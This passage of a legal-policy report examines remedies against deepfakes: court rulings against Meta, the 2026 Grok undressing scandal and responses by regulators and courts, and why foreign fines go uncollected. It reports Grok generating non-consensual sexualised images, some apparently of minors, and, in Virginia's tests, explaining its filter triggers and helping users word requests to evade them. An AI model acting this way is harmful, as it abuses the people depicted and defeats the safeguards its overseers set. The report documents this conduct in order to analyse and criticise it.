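In Germany, a claimant in the actor's position has won a court order against Meta. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter, found deepfake videos on Facebook in which he appeared to promote weight-loss products. His lawyer complained to Meta about one video in June 2024, but a nearly identical one remained available. In March 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that Meta should have blocked the second video without another complaint, because it already had notice of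 the first. The ruling helps when new adverts replace old ones, but only if they are close copies. The order was a temporary injunction and awarded no damages.

An EU ruling of December 2025 may help victims win damages from the sites that publish fake content about them. In *Russmedia*, an anonymous user had placed an advert on a Romanian marketplace site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The EU Court of Justice held that the site's operator was responsible under data protection law for the personal data in the advert. The operator should have checked before publication whether the advertiser was the woman shown or had her consent, and it could not rely on the immunity for hosts. The duty to check in advance concerned sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, which fits a sexual deepfake posted as an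 advert but probably not a deepfake of a fully clothed actor recommending shares. Ordinary social media posts may also be treated differently from adverts.

Indian courts have moved quickly against unknown advertisers. In May 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of fake videos in which Ankur Warikoo, a financial educator, seemed to invite people into stock-tip groups, and barred the unidentified makers from using his likeness. The film stars Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan went further that year, seeking about $450,000 from Google and others over AI videos.

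In Japan, the entrepreneur Yusaku Maezawa sued Meta for one yen in 2024, mainly to get a ruling that showing fake adverts with his face was illegal. Four people who had lost money through celebrity adverts also sued Meta's Japanese company, for about ¥23 million. Their claim depends on whether a network has a duty to investigate an advert before accepting payment for it.

### What the actor and the Manchester woman could expect

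An actor who lives in Cologne is fairly well placed to sue. The social network's European company is probably in Ireland, but *eDate* lets a German court hear the case, and an Irish court has to honour the judgment. The actor could ask for a temporary injunction like Hirschhausen's, and the court could fine the network if it disobeyed. German legal fees follow a statutory scale, so this might cost several thousand euros, most of which the network would have to repay if it lost. The actor could also claim from the fraudsters what a licence for the endorsement would have cost, perhaps six figures for a famous actor, but the likely defendant is a shell company with a stand-in director, so the money may be hard to collect.

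If the actor lives in London, the claim is harder. English law offers passing off, and legal fees are much higher than in Germany. For scale, X's bill before the British Columbia tribunal was about US$119,000, and an American case like Forrest's could cost several times as much.

The investors have lost money, but a fraud judgment against people who never appear in court is no easier to enforce abroad. British investors may do better by asking their bank for a refund. Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000. Payments sent abroad don't qualify.

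The Manchester woman's prospects depend on where the maker lives. The best English benchmark is *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), in which the High Court awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her and posted the images online. Those images were real, and she had suffered lasting psychiatric harm, so an award for a fake might be lower. If the Manchester woman were awarded £40,000 and the case cost her £25,000, including a £2,000 court fee, full payment would bring her about £56,700, because the loser normally pays about two-thirds of the winner's costs. Even if she were certain to win, suing would make financial sense only if the maker were more than 44 per cent likely to pay (£25,000 divided by £56,700).

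If he lives in Brazil, translation, service and Brazilian lawyers might add £20,000 that she can't recover. The chance of payment would then have to exceed 79 per cent for suing to be worthwhile, and few strangers abroad are that likely to pay. Suing him in Brazil from the start would avoid the need to have a foreign judgment recognised there, but she would have to run the case from another continent. The costs below are rough estimates.

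| Claim | Likely cost | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Actor in Cologne against the network | Several thousand euros, mostly recoverable | Removal of the advert and close copies; no damages |
| Actor against the network in the United States | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Years of argument, perhaps a settlement |
| Actor against the fraudsters | Tens of thousands of pounds | A default judgment that nobody pays |
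| Manchester woman against a maker in England | About £25,000 | Damages, if he has a job or savings |
| Manchester woman against a maker in Brazil | About £45,000 | A judgment that Brazil may not recognise |
| Manchester woman against the nudify tool's company | £25,000 or more, unless lawyers work for free | Probably a default judgment |

A private person thus has a good chance of collecting damages from only one defendant in the two cases, the man in Manchester with a salary. If a criminal court convicts him of sharing the images, it can also order him to compensate the victim, who would not have to pay for a lawsuit. She has good reason to go to the police before hiring a lawyer to claim damages, unless the time limit for suing is close. That limit is generally six years for a harassment claim in England.

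## Making an AI company change its tool: the Grok case

Even if a court makes the man in Manchester pay, other people can still use the same software to make fakes. Preventing that means making the provider change the tool, and the provider is usually abroad. Many states tried to force such a change at the same time with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's American company xAI. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of his social network X could have Grok edit pictures posted there. Users asked it to undress women and children in the pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly.

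Grok is an easier target than most nudify tools, because xAI has a famous owner, a sister company in Dublin and paying customers in many countries. If states can't make xAI change Grok, they have little hope against an operator hidden behind a company in the Seychelles. They would learn much less about their chances against such an operator if they succeeded with Grok.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes four ways to reach Grok: a public account on X that answers users' posts, a Grok function inside X, a website and a standalone app. A button on X opens any picture in Grok for editing, and another in Grok shares the result on X. xAI runs the model, X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin runs X in Britain and most of Europe, and X Corp in Texas runs X elsewhere. Most of the regulators' difficulties came from rules that cover some of these routes or companies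 but not others.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, or about 190 a minute. The centre classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted and scaled up the result. About 65 per cent were sexualised, a category that included people in underwear or swimwear. The researchers examined only the images, not the requests for them, so they couldn't tell how many showed real people who had not agreed.

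The centre also estimated that 23,338 of the images appeared to show children. It based that number on about 100 pictures in its sample, so the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, before allowing for mistakes about age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition.

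The New York Times counted only women and found at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, a figure cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. That is about 200,000 a day, not far below the other estimate's rate of about 270,000. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found people in "minimal attire" in more than half. About 2 per cent appeared to be minors, four times the share in the other sample. The two groups probably judged age differently, and AI Forensics may have counted children in ordinary clothes.

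None of these totals includes pictures that people made in the app or on the website and never posted on X.

### Three governments block the chatbot

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day (Legendre and Chopra, 2026, *Pressure piles on Musk's X to curb sexualised deepfakes*). The Philippines announced its own block on 15 January. In all three countries, officials can order internet providers to block a service without first proving a case in court, which is why they could act within three weeks of the feature's launch.

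The governments used the blocks to bargain. Malaysia's communications minister complained that X had not fixed the problem "in totality" and promised to lift the restriction once it had. The Philippines went ahead with its block although X had announced new limits the day before, and officials said they would watch whether the company kept its promises. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access in the week of 19 January, and Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

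A block of this kind is crude. People who used Grok for homework or translation lost access too, while anyone with a VPN could still reach it. The three governments also left X itself available. A block applies only to users in the country that imposes it, so it did not protect a woman in Jakarta from a man in Texas who had her photograph unless it led xAI to change the tool for him as well.

### What X changed in January, and where

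The companies say that xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children on about 4 January. On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures, but X was charging for the service. The companies later argued that the change ended anonymous use. This has some value for a victim, because police can ask for a subscriber's payment record.

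On 14 January X announced two further limits. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X would also geo-block the use of Grok to show a person in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" in countries that outlaw such pictures.

The geo-block depended on X's reading of each country's law, and many of those laws had gaps. On 14 January, neither France nor England punished people for making a sexual deepfake of an adult without sharing it. England's creation offence began three weeks later. On a strict reading, X could have left the function on in both countries for people who kept the results to themselves. The geo-block was also based on the user's location, so it did not protect the Manchester woman if the person with her photograph was in a country without such a law.

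The companies' lawyers later wrote that strict safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January, covering the Grok function inside X, the chatbot on its website and the Grok account. If that was true, the geo-block hardly mattered any more for pictures of real people.

Journalists found otherwise. On 16 January, The Guardian reported making short videos that stripped fully clothed women to bikinis, then posting such material on X, where anybody with an account could see it within seconds. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even after users told it that the person had not consented. Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States sent Grok photographs of themselves and one another. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of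 43 (67 per cent) at the end of the month. With so few requests, the fall could be chance.

### Britain's law covers part of the tool

Ofcom (2026) wrote to X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Among other things, it is examining whether X assessed the risks before significantly changing its service and whether it took illegal images down quickly.

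On 3 February Ofcom (2026) admitted that it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images. The Online Safety Act covers only search engines, services where users share content, and services that publish pornography. A fake that Grok posts on X is covered because other users can see it. The Act generally does not cover the same fake made in a private chat with Grok unless it is pornographic. Even then, the provider's duty is to check viewers' ages, which does not protect the person shown in the image.

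Later that month, ministers promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but a new duty can't cover what Grok did in January. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had broader scope to act. It is investigating whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images.

Ofcom has used its powers to demand information, and according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, it planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March. The latest entry in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), dated 14 October, reports no finding. By then Ofcom had discovered a fault, not directly related to the reports about Grok, that sometimes let accounts without a verified age reach pornography on X. X fixed it immediately, and Ofcom then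 dropped the part of the case about children, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content.

Nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which sets out its case and gives the company a chance to reply. It aims to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, the remedy will cover only people in Britain.

### Brussels and Dublin

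The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January, six days after the last of the January safeguards. The case rests on the duties of very large platforms, which eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists as assessing systemic risks, reducing them and undergoing independent audits. The Commission can therefore ask whether X considered the consequences of adding an image editor to a social network, without having to prove that any particular image was illegal.

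X apparently did not consider the risks from Grok, at least on paper. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The main legal question is whether X had to assess Grok, since the duties apply to the platform and another company makes Grok. Vergnolle argues that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Her argument is persuasive for a tool with an edit button under every picture on the platform. If the Commission accepted a narrower reading, a platform could avoid the rules by putting its riskiest feature in a separate company.

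As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the Grok case. IT-Online reports that the Commission opened an earlier case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, for breaches unrelated to fake nudes. At that pace, it would decide the Grok case in early 2028. It had already done some work on Grok before this case, asking X questions as early as September 2025, after the chatbot posted antisemitic material.

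The Commission did move quickly to protect evidence. It ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). That deadline is a few weeks away, so the Commission will need to extend the order if it wants X to keep the records until the investigation ends.

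Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own inquiry in February. It is X's lead regulator under EU data protection law because X's European company is in Dublin. Neither the Irish nor the British data protection regulator seems to have published a decision in its inquiry.

### The Amsterdam injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, acted without waiting for regulators. On 4 February it wrote to xAI and the two X companies demanding that they stop. They did not answer until March. On 19 February it asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order, which the court granted on 26 March. In *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, Jahangir (2026) calls the order the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such material.

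All three defendants were foreign, so the judge began with jurisdiction. EU data protection law lets people sue, in the country where they live, a company that controls their personal data, and xAI's privacy policy named it as the controller for residents of the Netherlands. The judge also accepted jurisdiction over the claims against X Corp because they were so closely connected to those against xAI that it made sense to hear them together. Both sides had assumed that Dutch law applied, so the court did not have to decide which country's law governs an online wrong. Dutch law also lets a foundation sue in the public interest without naming the people it represents, so no victim had to appear in court.

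The companies said that they shared the foundation's aims and had already solved the problem. On 6 March their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed non-consensual intimate images. On 9 March Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a man, and Grok, without checking whether he consented, produced a video of him undressing. The companies replied that when they repeated the foundation's prompts, the Grok function inside X refused them.

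The judge was not convinced by the companies' claims about their safeguards. They said Grok could no longer produce child sexual abuse material, but also argued that no one could guarantee this completely. Their list of protected services left out the standalone app. They had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, because doing so is illegal, so they could hardly be certain of the result. Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, which the companies then failed to dispel.

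xAI also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge held that this did not matter for an injunction. xAI controls what Grok can do, so the court could order it to prevent unlawful images whether or not it was liable for them alongside the users. Jahangir sees the same logic in *Russmedia*, the EU ruling on the Romanian marketplace site, although the Amsterdam judge did not cite that case.

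| Company | What the court prohibited |
|---|---|
| xAI | Undressing residents of the Netherlands without their express consent; producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, Dublin | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaks either prohibition |
| X Corp, Texas | Offering Grok on X while xAI breaks the first prohibition |

X Corp got a narrower order because it does not serve the Netherlands, and the judge had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people that circulate elsewhere. The judge rejected that limit for real people, because when X helps to spread a fake of a Dutch resident abroad, the damage still occurs in the Netherlands.

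The order therefore protects only residents of the Netherlands, as Golunova (2026) describes it in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*. Offlimits (2026) reads it as a worldwide ban, since Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives and so can't undress anyone without risking a breach. xAI would have to treat the order that way to be sure of complying. The Manchester woman would benefit if xAI complied by changing Grok for everyone, but she couldn't invoke the order if it didn't.

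Each company owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day of non-compliance, up to €10 million. A company that ignored the order from the start would reach its cap after 100 days, around early July. Together, the three companies could owe at most €30 million. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

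There seems to be no public report of an appeal or of any penalty paid. The companies may have complied, or Offlimits may not have proved a breach. Under Dutch procedure the winner has to collect the penalties, and each day's penalty lapses after six months unless the winner acts to preserve it. Offlimits would also need evidence of fakes that show residents of the Netherlands, because the order doesn't cover fakes of people who live elsewhere. Clubic reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, but they showed celebrities and an American politician.

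### American states

xAI and X Corp are American, so an American state can proceed against them without a treaty or a foreign court's cooperation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. In March three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore filed lawsuits.

Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, the first of its kind in the United States, targets the software itself. xAI challenged the law as unconstitutional. A federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). The law therefore remained in force as of early September. A final win for xAI could endanger similar laws in other states.

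In July xAI sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. This was the company's first lawsuit against a user, and at the time xAI was also defending lawsuits that blame the company (Stanciuc 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The suit fits the argument xAI made and lost in Amsterdam. If the allegation is true, Grok's filters failed to stop the man, and the suit doesn't explain why.

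On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and X Corp in their own state courts. The details here come from Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a WIRED report. The states allege that the company deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. They cite internal safety instructions to "presume good faith" and not to take the word "girl" as proof that a request concerned a minor. They also allege that tens of thousands of reports from xAI to NCMEC, the American clearing house, were incomplete, and that this prevented NCMEC from acting in 90 per cent of those cases.

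Virginia's investigators tested Grok shortly before filing and found its protections inconsistent and ineffective. Grok explained which words triggered its filters and helped write requests that avoided them. It never asked whether a photograph showed a real person who had consented. If that is accurate, the "stringent" safeguards of January were easy to get around ten months later.

### Which pressure moved the company

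Most of the known changes to Grok came within about three weeks of the feature's launch, when several pressures arrived almost at once.

| January 2026 | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | Press reports and public anger | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children |
| 5 | Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline | Image generation through the Grok account limited to subscribers |
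| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| 14 | California opens its investigation; 28 civil society groups ask Apple and Google to drop Grok and X from their app stores | Limits on editing real people; geo-block announced |
| 15 | The Philippines announces a block | |
| By 20 | | Worldwide safeguards, by the companies' account |
| 26 | The Commission opens its investigation | |

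The Commission's formal investigation, the Irish inquiry and the Amsterdam case all began after the last change in the table, so they can't have caused any of the changes, though X may have expected these proceedings. No authority had fined anyone over Grok's images by then. The first filters came before Ofcom's letter, and bad publicity is the most likely reason for them.

The geo-block is the strongest evidence that government pressure influenced X. A company worried only about its reputation or its place in the app stores would have little reason to switch off a function country by country according to local law. Two days before X's announcement, Ofcom had pointed out that a platform can protect people in Britain without restricting what users elsewhere see. The announcement closely matches that suggestion, but X could equally have been responding to the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia,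 and the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

The blocks probably did more to produce the wider safeguards of 20 January. Malaysia had named its condition on the 15th and restored access on the 23rd, which looks like a bargain that both sides kept. But California's cease-and-desist letter and The Guardian's tests came in the same days, and xAI may have needed another week to finish the work. xAI had another reason to fix the problem quickly, because it was about to be sold to a company preparing for a stock market listing.

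Nobody knows how much the changes achieved. The large counts stop on about 8 January, before X limited the feature. The later tests used a handful of requests each, so they show that Grok could still make these images but not how many it was making.

*X’s Grok deepfake controversy exposes fragmented global online safety enforcement* (Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter, 2026), a January commentary, contrasted the quick bans in Asia with the more gradual steps in Britain and the EU. The bans were faster partly because the governments had to prove so little, but a government with the same power could also use it against a chatbot that criticises ministers. Ofcom must meet a high legal bar before it can ask a court for a block, which protects lawful speech but gives X more time.

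There is less evidence of changes to Grok after January. The Amsterdam order came 50 days after the first letter, and no public test has shown whether Grok still generates undressed images of Dutch residents. The only change X clearly made in response to a regulator was to fix its age checks, after Ofcom found a specific fault and showed it to the company. Virginia and Oregon are seeking civil penalties, but they also point to a settlement Meta reached this summer with 51 US states and territories, which required extensive changes to its products. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, worries that companies this large treat fines as a routine expense.

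## Fining a foreign company and collecting the money

Many foreign companies don't pay their fines. A regulator can seize assets a company holds in the regulator's own country, but courts elsewhere won't normally collect the rest of the fine.

### Why foreign courts won't collect a fine

Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in *The Antelope*, an 1825 US Supreme Court case about a captured slave ship: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Collecting a fine is an act of government, so a state can't send its own bailiffs abroad to do it or use another state's bailiffs unless that state agrees. EU members have agreed to collect many of one another's fines, but Britain left that system at the end of 2020.

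A penalty doesn't have to be criminal to fall under this rule. The usual test is whether it punishes a wrong against the public, and it comes from a dispute over a debt owed to the American railway owner Collis Huntington. New York law made a company director named Attrill personally liable for the debt because he had signed a false statement about the company's capital. Huntington won in New York and then tried to collect from Attrill's property in Maryland and Ontario, where Attrill argued that the liability was a punishment. The US Supreme Court in 1892 and the Privy Council in London in 1893 both rejected that argument because the money repaid a creditor.

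Ofcom's fines fail that test because the money goes to the British Treasury. The C$100,000 penalty against X in British Columbia also fails because it goes to the province. The Dutch daily penalties over Grok are harder to classify because a private foundation collects them. Most American states also have a statute on enforcing foreign money judgments, based on a uniform text that excludes fines and other penalties.

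The same reluctance protects people from foreign governments. Russian courts ordered Google to restore Russian channels that YouTube had blocked and imposed a daily penalty that kept doubling. By late 2024 the total exceeded the world's annual economic output. Russia seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which went bankrupt, but Russia has had little prospect of collecting the rest.

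### What Ofcom has collected

The best figures on Britain's record come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October in which Ofcom's head of online safety answered questions from a House of Lords committee. By that date, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount imposed. Outsiders had little information about payments before the letter. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2026), a minister said in April that Ofcom doesn't routinely publish when companies pay.

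Two weeks after the letter, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. The political blog Guido Fawkes, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, reported that companies had paid two of 11 fines. Eleven is the number of companies, not fines, so the blog greatly understated the number of unpaid fines. It also reported that four of the sites had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged. Griffiths gave no such breakdown, so those two numbers depend on the blog's account of the hearing.

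Ofcom's announcements also describe fined providers blocking British visitors. On 9 July, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £600,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for answering an information request late. That provider had already blocked British visitors. Another, which Ofcom fined £700,000, introduced age checks and then blocked British visitors anyway.

One of the two companies that paid runs a nudify tool. In November 2025 Ofcom fined it £50,000 for lacking age checks to keep children from seeing pornography, plus £5,000 for failing to comply with an information request (BBC News, *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*). Ofcom did not fine it for making nude images of women without their consent.

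The company blocked British visitors shortly after the investigation opened, and Ofcom took this into account when it set the fine. The company later paid, and Ofcom closed the case but still monitors the service. Because of the block, people in Britain now need a VPN to use the tool, but someone in Madrid can still use it without one on a photograph of a woman in Manchester.

The other payer was probably First Time Videos, a pornography company that Ofcom (2026) fined £80,000 in June. Ofcom hasn't said so explicitly, but £55,000 and £80,000 add up to exactly £135,000.

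Griffiths described how Ofcom pursues the others. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom gets a court judgment for the debt and sends in bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom often needs foreign police and private investigators to find people and property, and then a foreign court willing to recognise the British judgment. Some providers have deliberately registered in places where the company register discloses little. Ofcom has started work to recover every overdue fine, but under the rule in *The Antelope*, finding the money abroad does not guarantee that Ofcom can collect it.

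The figures make Ofcom look weaker than it is, because it started with small, risky services, nearly all of them overseas. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily. That is likely, but Ofcom has not yet tested it.

### 4chan goes to court

The best-known refusal came from 4chan, the American forum whose "Adult Requests" board matches people who want fakes with people who make them. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reproduces long passages of the court's opinion, including Ofcom's reasons for applying British law. 4chan told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that Britons were its second-largest group of users after Americans, at over 7 per cent, which would be about 1.4 million people.

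On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site. It also asked for the company's worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to calculate fines. 4chan didn't supply either. On 12 August Ofcom sent a provisional notice threatening a fine, and 4chan replied that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom hadn't delivered the papers properly.

On 27 August 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington, asking the court to declare the Online Safety Act unenforceable against them, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025). Ofcom still fined 4chan £20,000 in October and added £100 a day, which reached its £6,000 cap after 60 days, as Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms. In the same reply, Ofcom refused to reveal how much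 it had spent on the American lawsuit, so outsiders can't compare that cost with the fines.

On 19 March 2026 it imposed three more, which Curcio (2026) itemises in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 |
| Inadequate assessment of illegal content risks | £50,000 |
| Missing information in the terms of service | £20,000 |
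| Total | £520,000 |

Wilkins (2026), in *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*, adds that Ofcom threatened a further £500 a day over the age checks for up to 60 days, a maximum of £30,000. Including the 2025 penalties, 4chan owes at least £546,000. None of these penalties is for the fakes that people order on the Adult Requests board, although a proper risk assessment would have had to cover them.

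Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom was close enough to the British government to be covered by the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which normally protects foreign governments and their agencies from civil suits in American courts. The Act makes an exception for commercial activity, but demanding risk assessments and imposing fines is regulation, which private businesses don't do. He wrote that the forums had failed because they wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

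The judge in the 4chan case expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated anybody's constitutional rights, but he did discuss in passing what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect in America. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, quotes the passages in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026). 4chan says it has nothing abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce a judgment in the United States, where 4chan could defend itself. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and the judge cited a 1995 decision that rejected a British libel award for this reason. He added that American courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments" in any case.

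Neither side had argued the last point, and these remarks don't bind other judges. But they cautiously restate the 1825 rule, and Curcio, who doesn't work for either side, reads them in much the same way.

The constitutional objection may be weaker than Byrne suggests. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. If Texas can demand age checks, a British fine for failing to have them isn't obviously repugnant to American values, although 4chan would say that it falls below the Texas threshold. But the rule against foreign penalties would protect 4chan even if an American state could make every one of the British demands.

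Dawes said in evidence in October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point where "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne describes this as an admission of defeat, but Dawes's statement was conditional. It accurately describes the law, and would have done so before 4chan sued.

4chan's remaining risk is that Ofcom asks a court for a business disruption measure, a court order requiring other firms to stop serving a site. Byrne says his client has "already priced that in".

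### The bills in Congress

American politicians have sided with the forums. Michael Rulli, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the GRANITE Act in the House of Representatives on 27 August 2026. Byrne (2026), in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*, calls it the first federal bill of its kind. According to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, it would bar state and federal courts from enforcing any foreign judgment, fine or order that carries out a foreign censorship law. In such cases it would also remove foreign governments' immunity, which defeated 4chan. Wyoming's House of Representatives had earlier passed a state version (ITIF, *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship*, 2026), but only Congress can change sovereign immunity, which is a matter of federal law.

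The HOMEFRONT Act, sponsored by another Ohio Republican, Warren Davidson, followed on 8 September. According to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026), it would stop American courts from enforcing foreign censorship laws that are inconsistent with the First Amendment, and stop government bodies from helping to investigate breaches of those laws. It would also prohibit extradition for breaking them and let Americans targeted under them sue the foreign government or regulator in American courts.

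The bills would change little about fines, since American courts already refuse to collect them. The larger change is the right to sue, which would let an American company take Ofcom to court over a letter. But Ofcom presumably keeps few assets in the United States, so a company that won damages would have trouble collecting them, as Ofcom does with fines on American companies.

Victims of likeness misuse have more reason to worry about the ban on cooperation. A British request for the login records behind a sexual deepfake depends on help from the US Justice Department, which has refused to help France with its case against X. HOMEFRONT would require such refusals whenever the foreign law conflicts with the First Amendment. A British prosecutor could answer that the US Take It Down Act punishes the same conduct, which should be enough if that Act survives constitutional challenge. GRANITE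 is riskier because, according to R Street, its definition includes any measure that "restricts or penalizes expression", which, read literally, covers a ban on sexual deepfakes.

Both bills were before Congress in late October, and GRANITE was pending in the House and the Senate. Like NO FAKES, they will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

Davidson's office also provides some evidence that regulators get substantial compliance without any power to collect fines. Ofcom had sent 197 formal information notices to businesses with American addresses by April 2026, and the office complains that almost all the recipients "quietly complied". Byrne counts only four sites that refused, all of them his clients. Both want to show how far Ofcom reaches, so they have no reason to exaggerate American firms' compliance for Ofcom's benefit. But answering a questionnaire costs much less than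 paying £600,000, and many of the recipients may be ordinary companies that would rather avoid a dispute with any government.

### Fining a company that wants to stay

X behaves differently from 4chan, although it objects to foreign regulators at least as strongly. In February 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent Twitter 31 questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later, and the company's report left some questions blank and answered others only in part. The commissioner fined X Corp A$610,500 that October. X argued that the notice was addressed to a company that no longer existed, but it lost at first instance and again on appeal in 2025.

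X eventually admitted the breach, and on 21 May 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a penalty that both sides had agreed on. X had 45 days to pay A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, and A$100,000 towards the commissioner's costs. By resisting, X delayed payment by more than two and a half years, but had to pay A$139,500 more than the original fine, plus its own lawyers' fees. Justice Wheelahan wanted a penalty near the maximum so that it would be "not simply a cost of doing business". It still seems to be one for a company the size of X, but he couldn't exceed the statutory maximum.

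The European Commission's fine of December 2025 was far larger, at €120 million. It concerned X's paid blue ticks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and shortcomings in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission fine, so a company normally pays provisionally or provides a bank guarantee while it waits. If it does neither, the EU's founding treaty lets the Commission enforce the decision in any member state, and national courts check only that the document is genuine. X's European company is in Dublin, so the Commission can enforce the fine without help from authorities in Texas.

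Large platforms in Britain also seem to prefer challenging Ofcom in court to ignoring it. Meta has not yet been fined but is already contesting the fine formula, arguing that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to impose fines of an unprecedented size, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies also challenged Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content, and lost.

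### What predicts payment

| Company | Fine | What it had locally | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify provider, Britain | £55,000 | Customers | Blocked Britain and paid |
| Pornography provider, Britain | £630,000 | Visitors | Blocked Britain; had not paid by October 2026 |
| 4chan, Britain | At least £546,000 | About 1.4 million visitors a month | Refused, and sued in Washington |
| X, Australia | A$650,000 | Users and advertisers | Fought for over two years, then agreed |
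| X, European Union | €120 million | A Dublin company, users and advertisers | Appealed |

Having customers in a country is evidently not enough to make a foreign company pay a fine there. 4chan advertises its British audience but still won't pay, because it has so far lost no British visitors by refusing. A regulator can use a company's customers as leverage only if it can credibly threaten to cut the company off from them.

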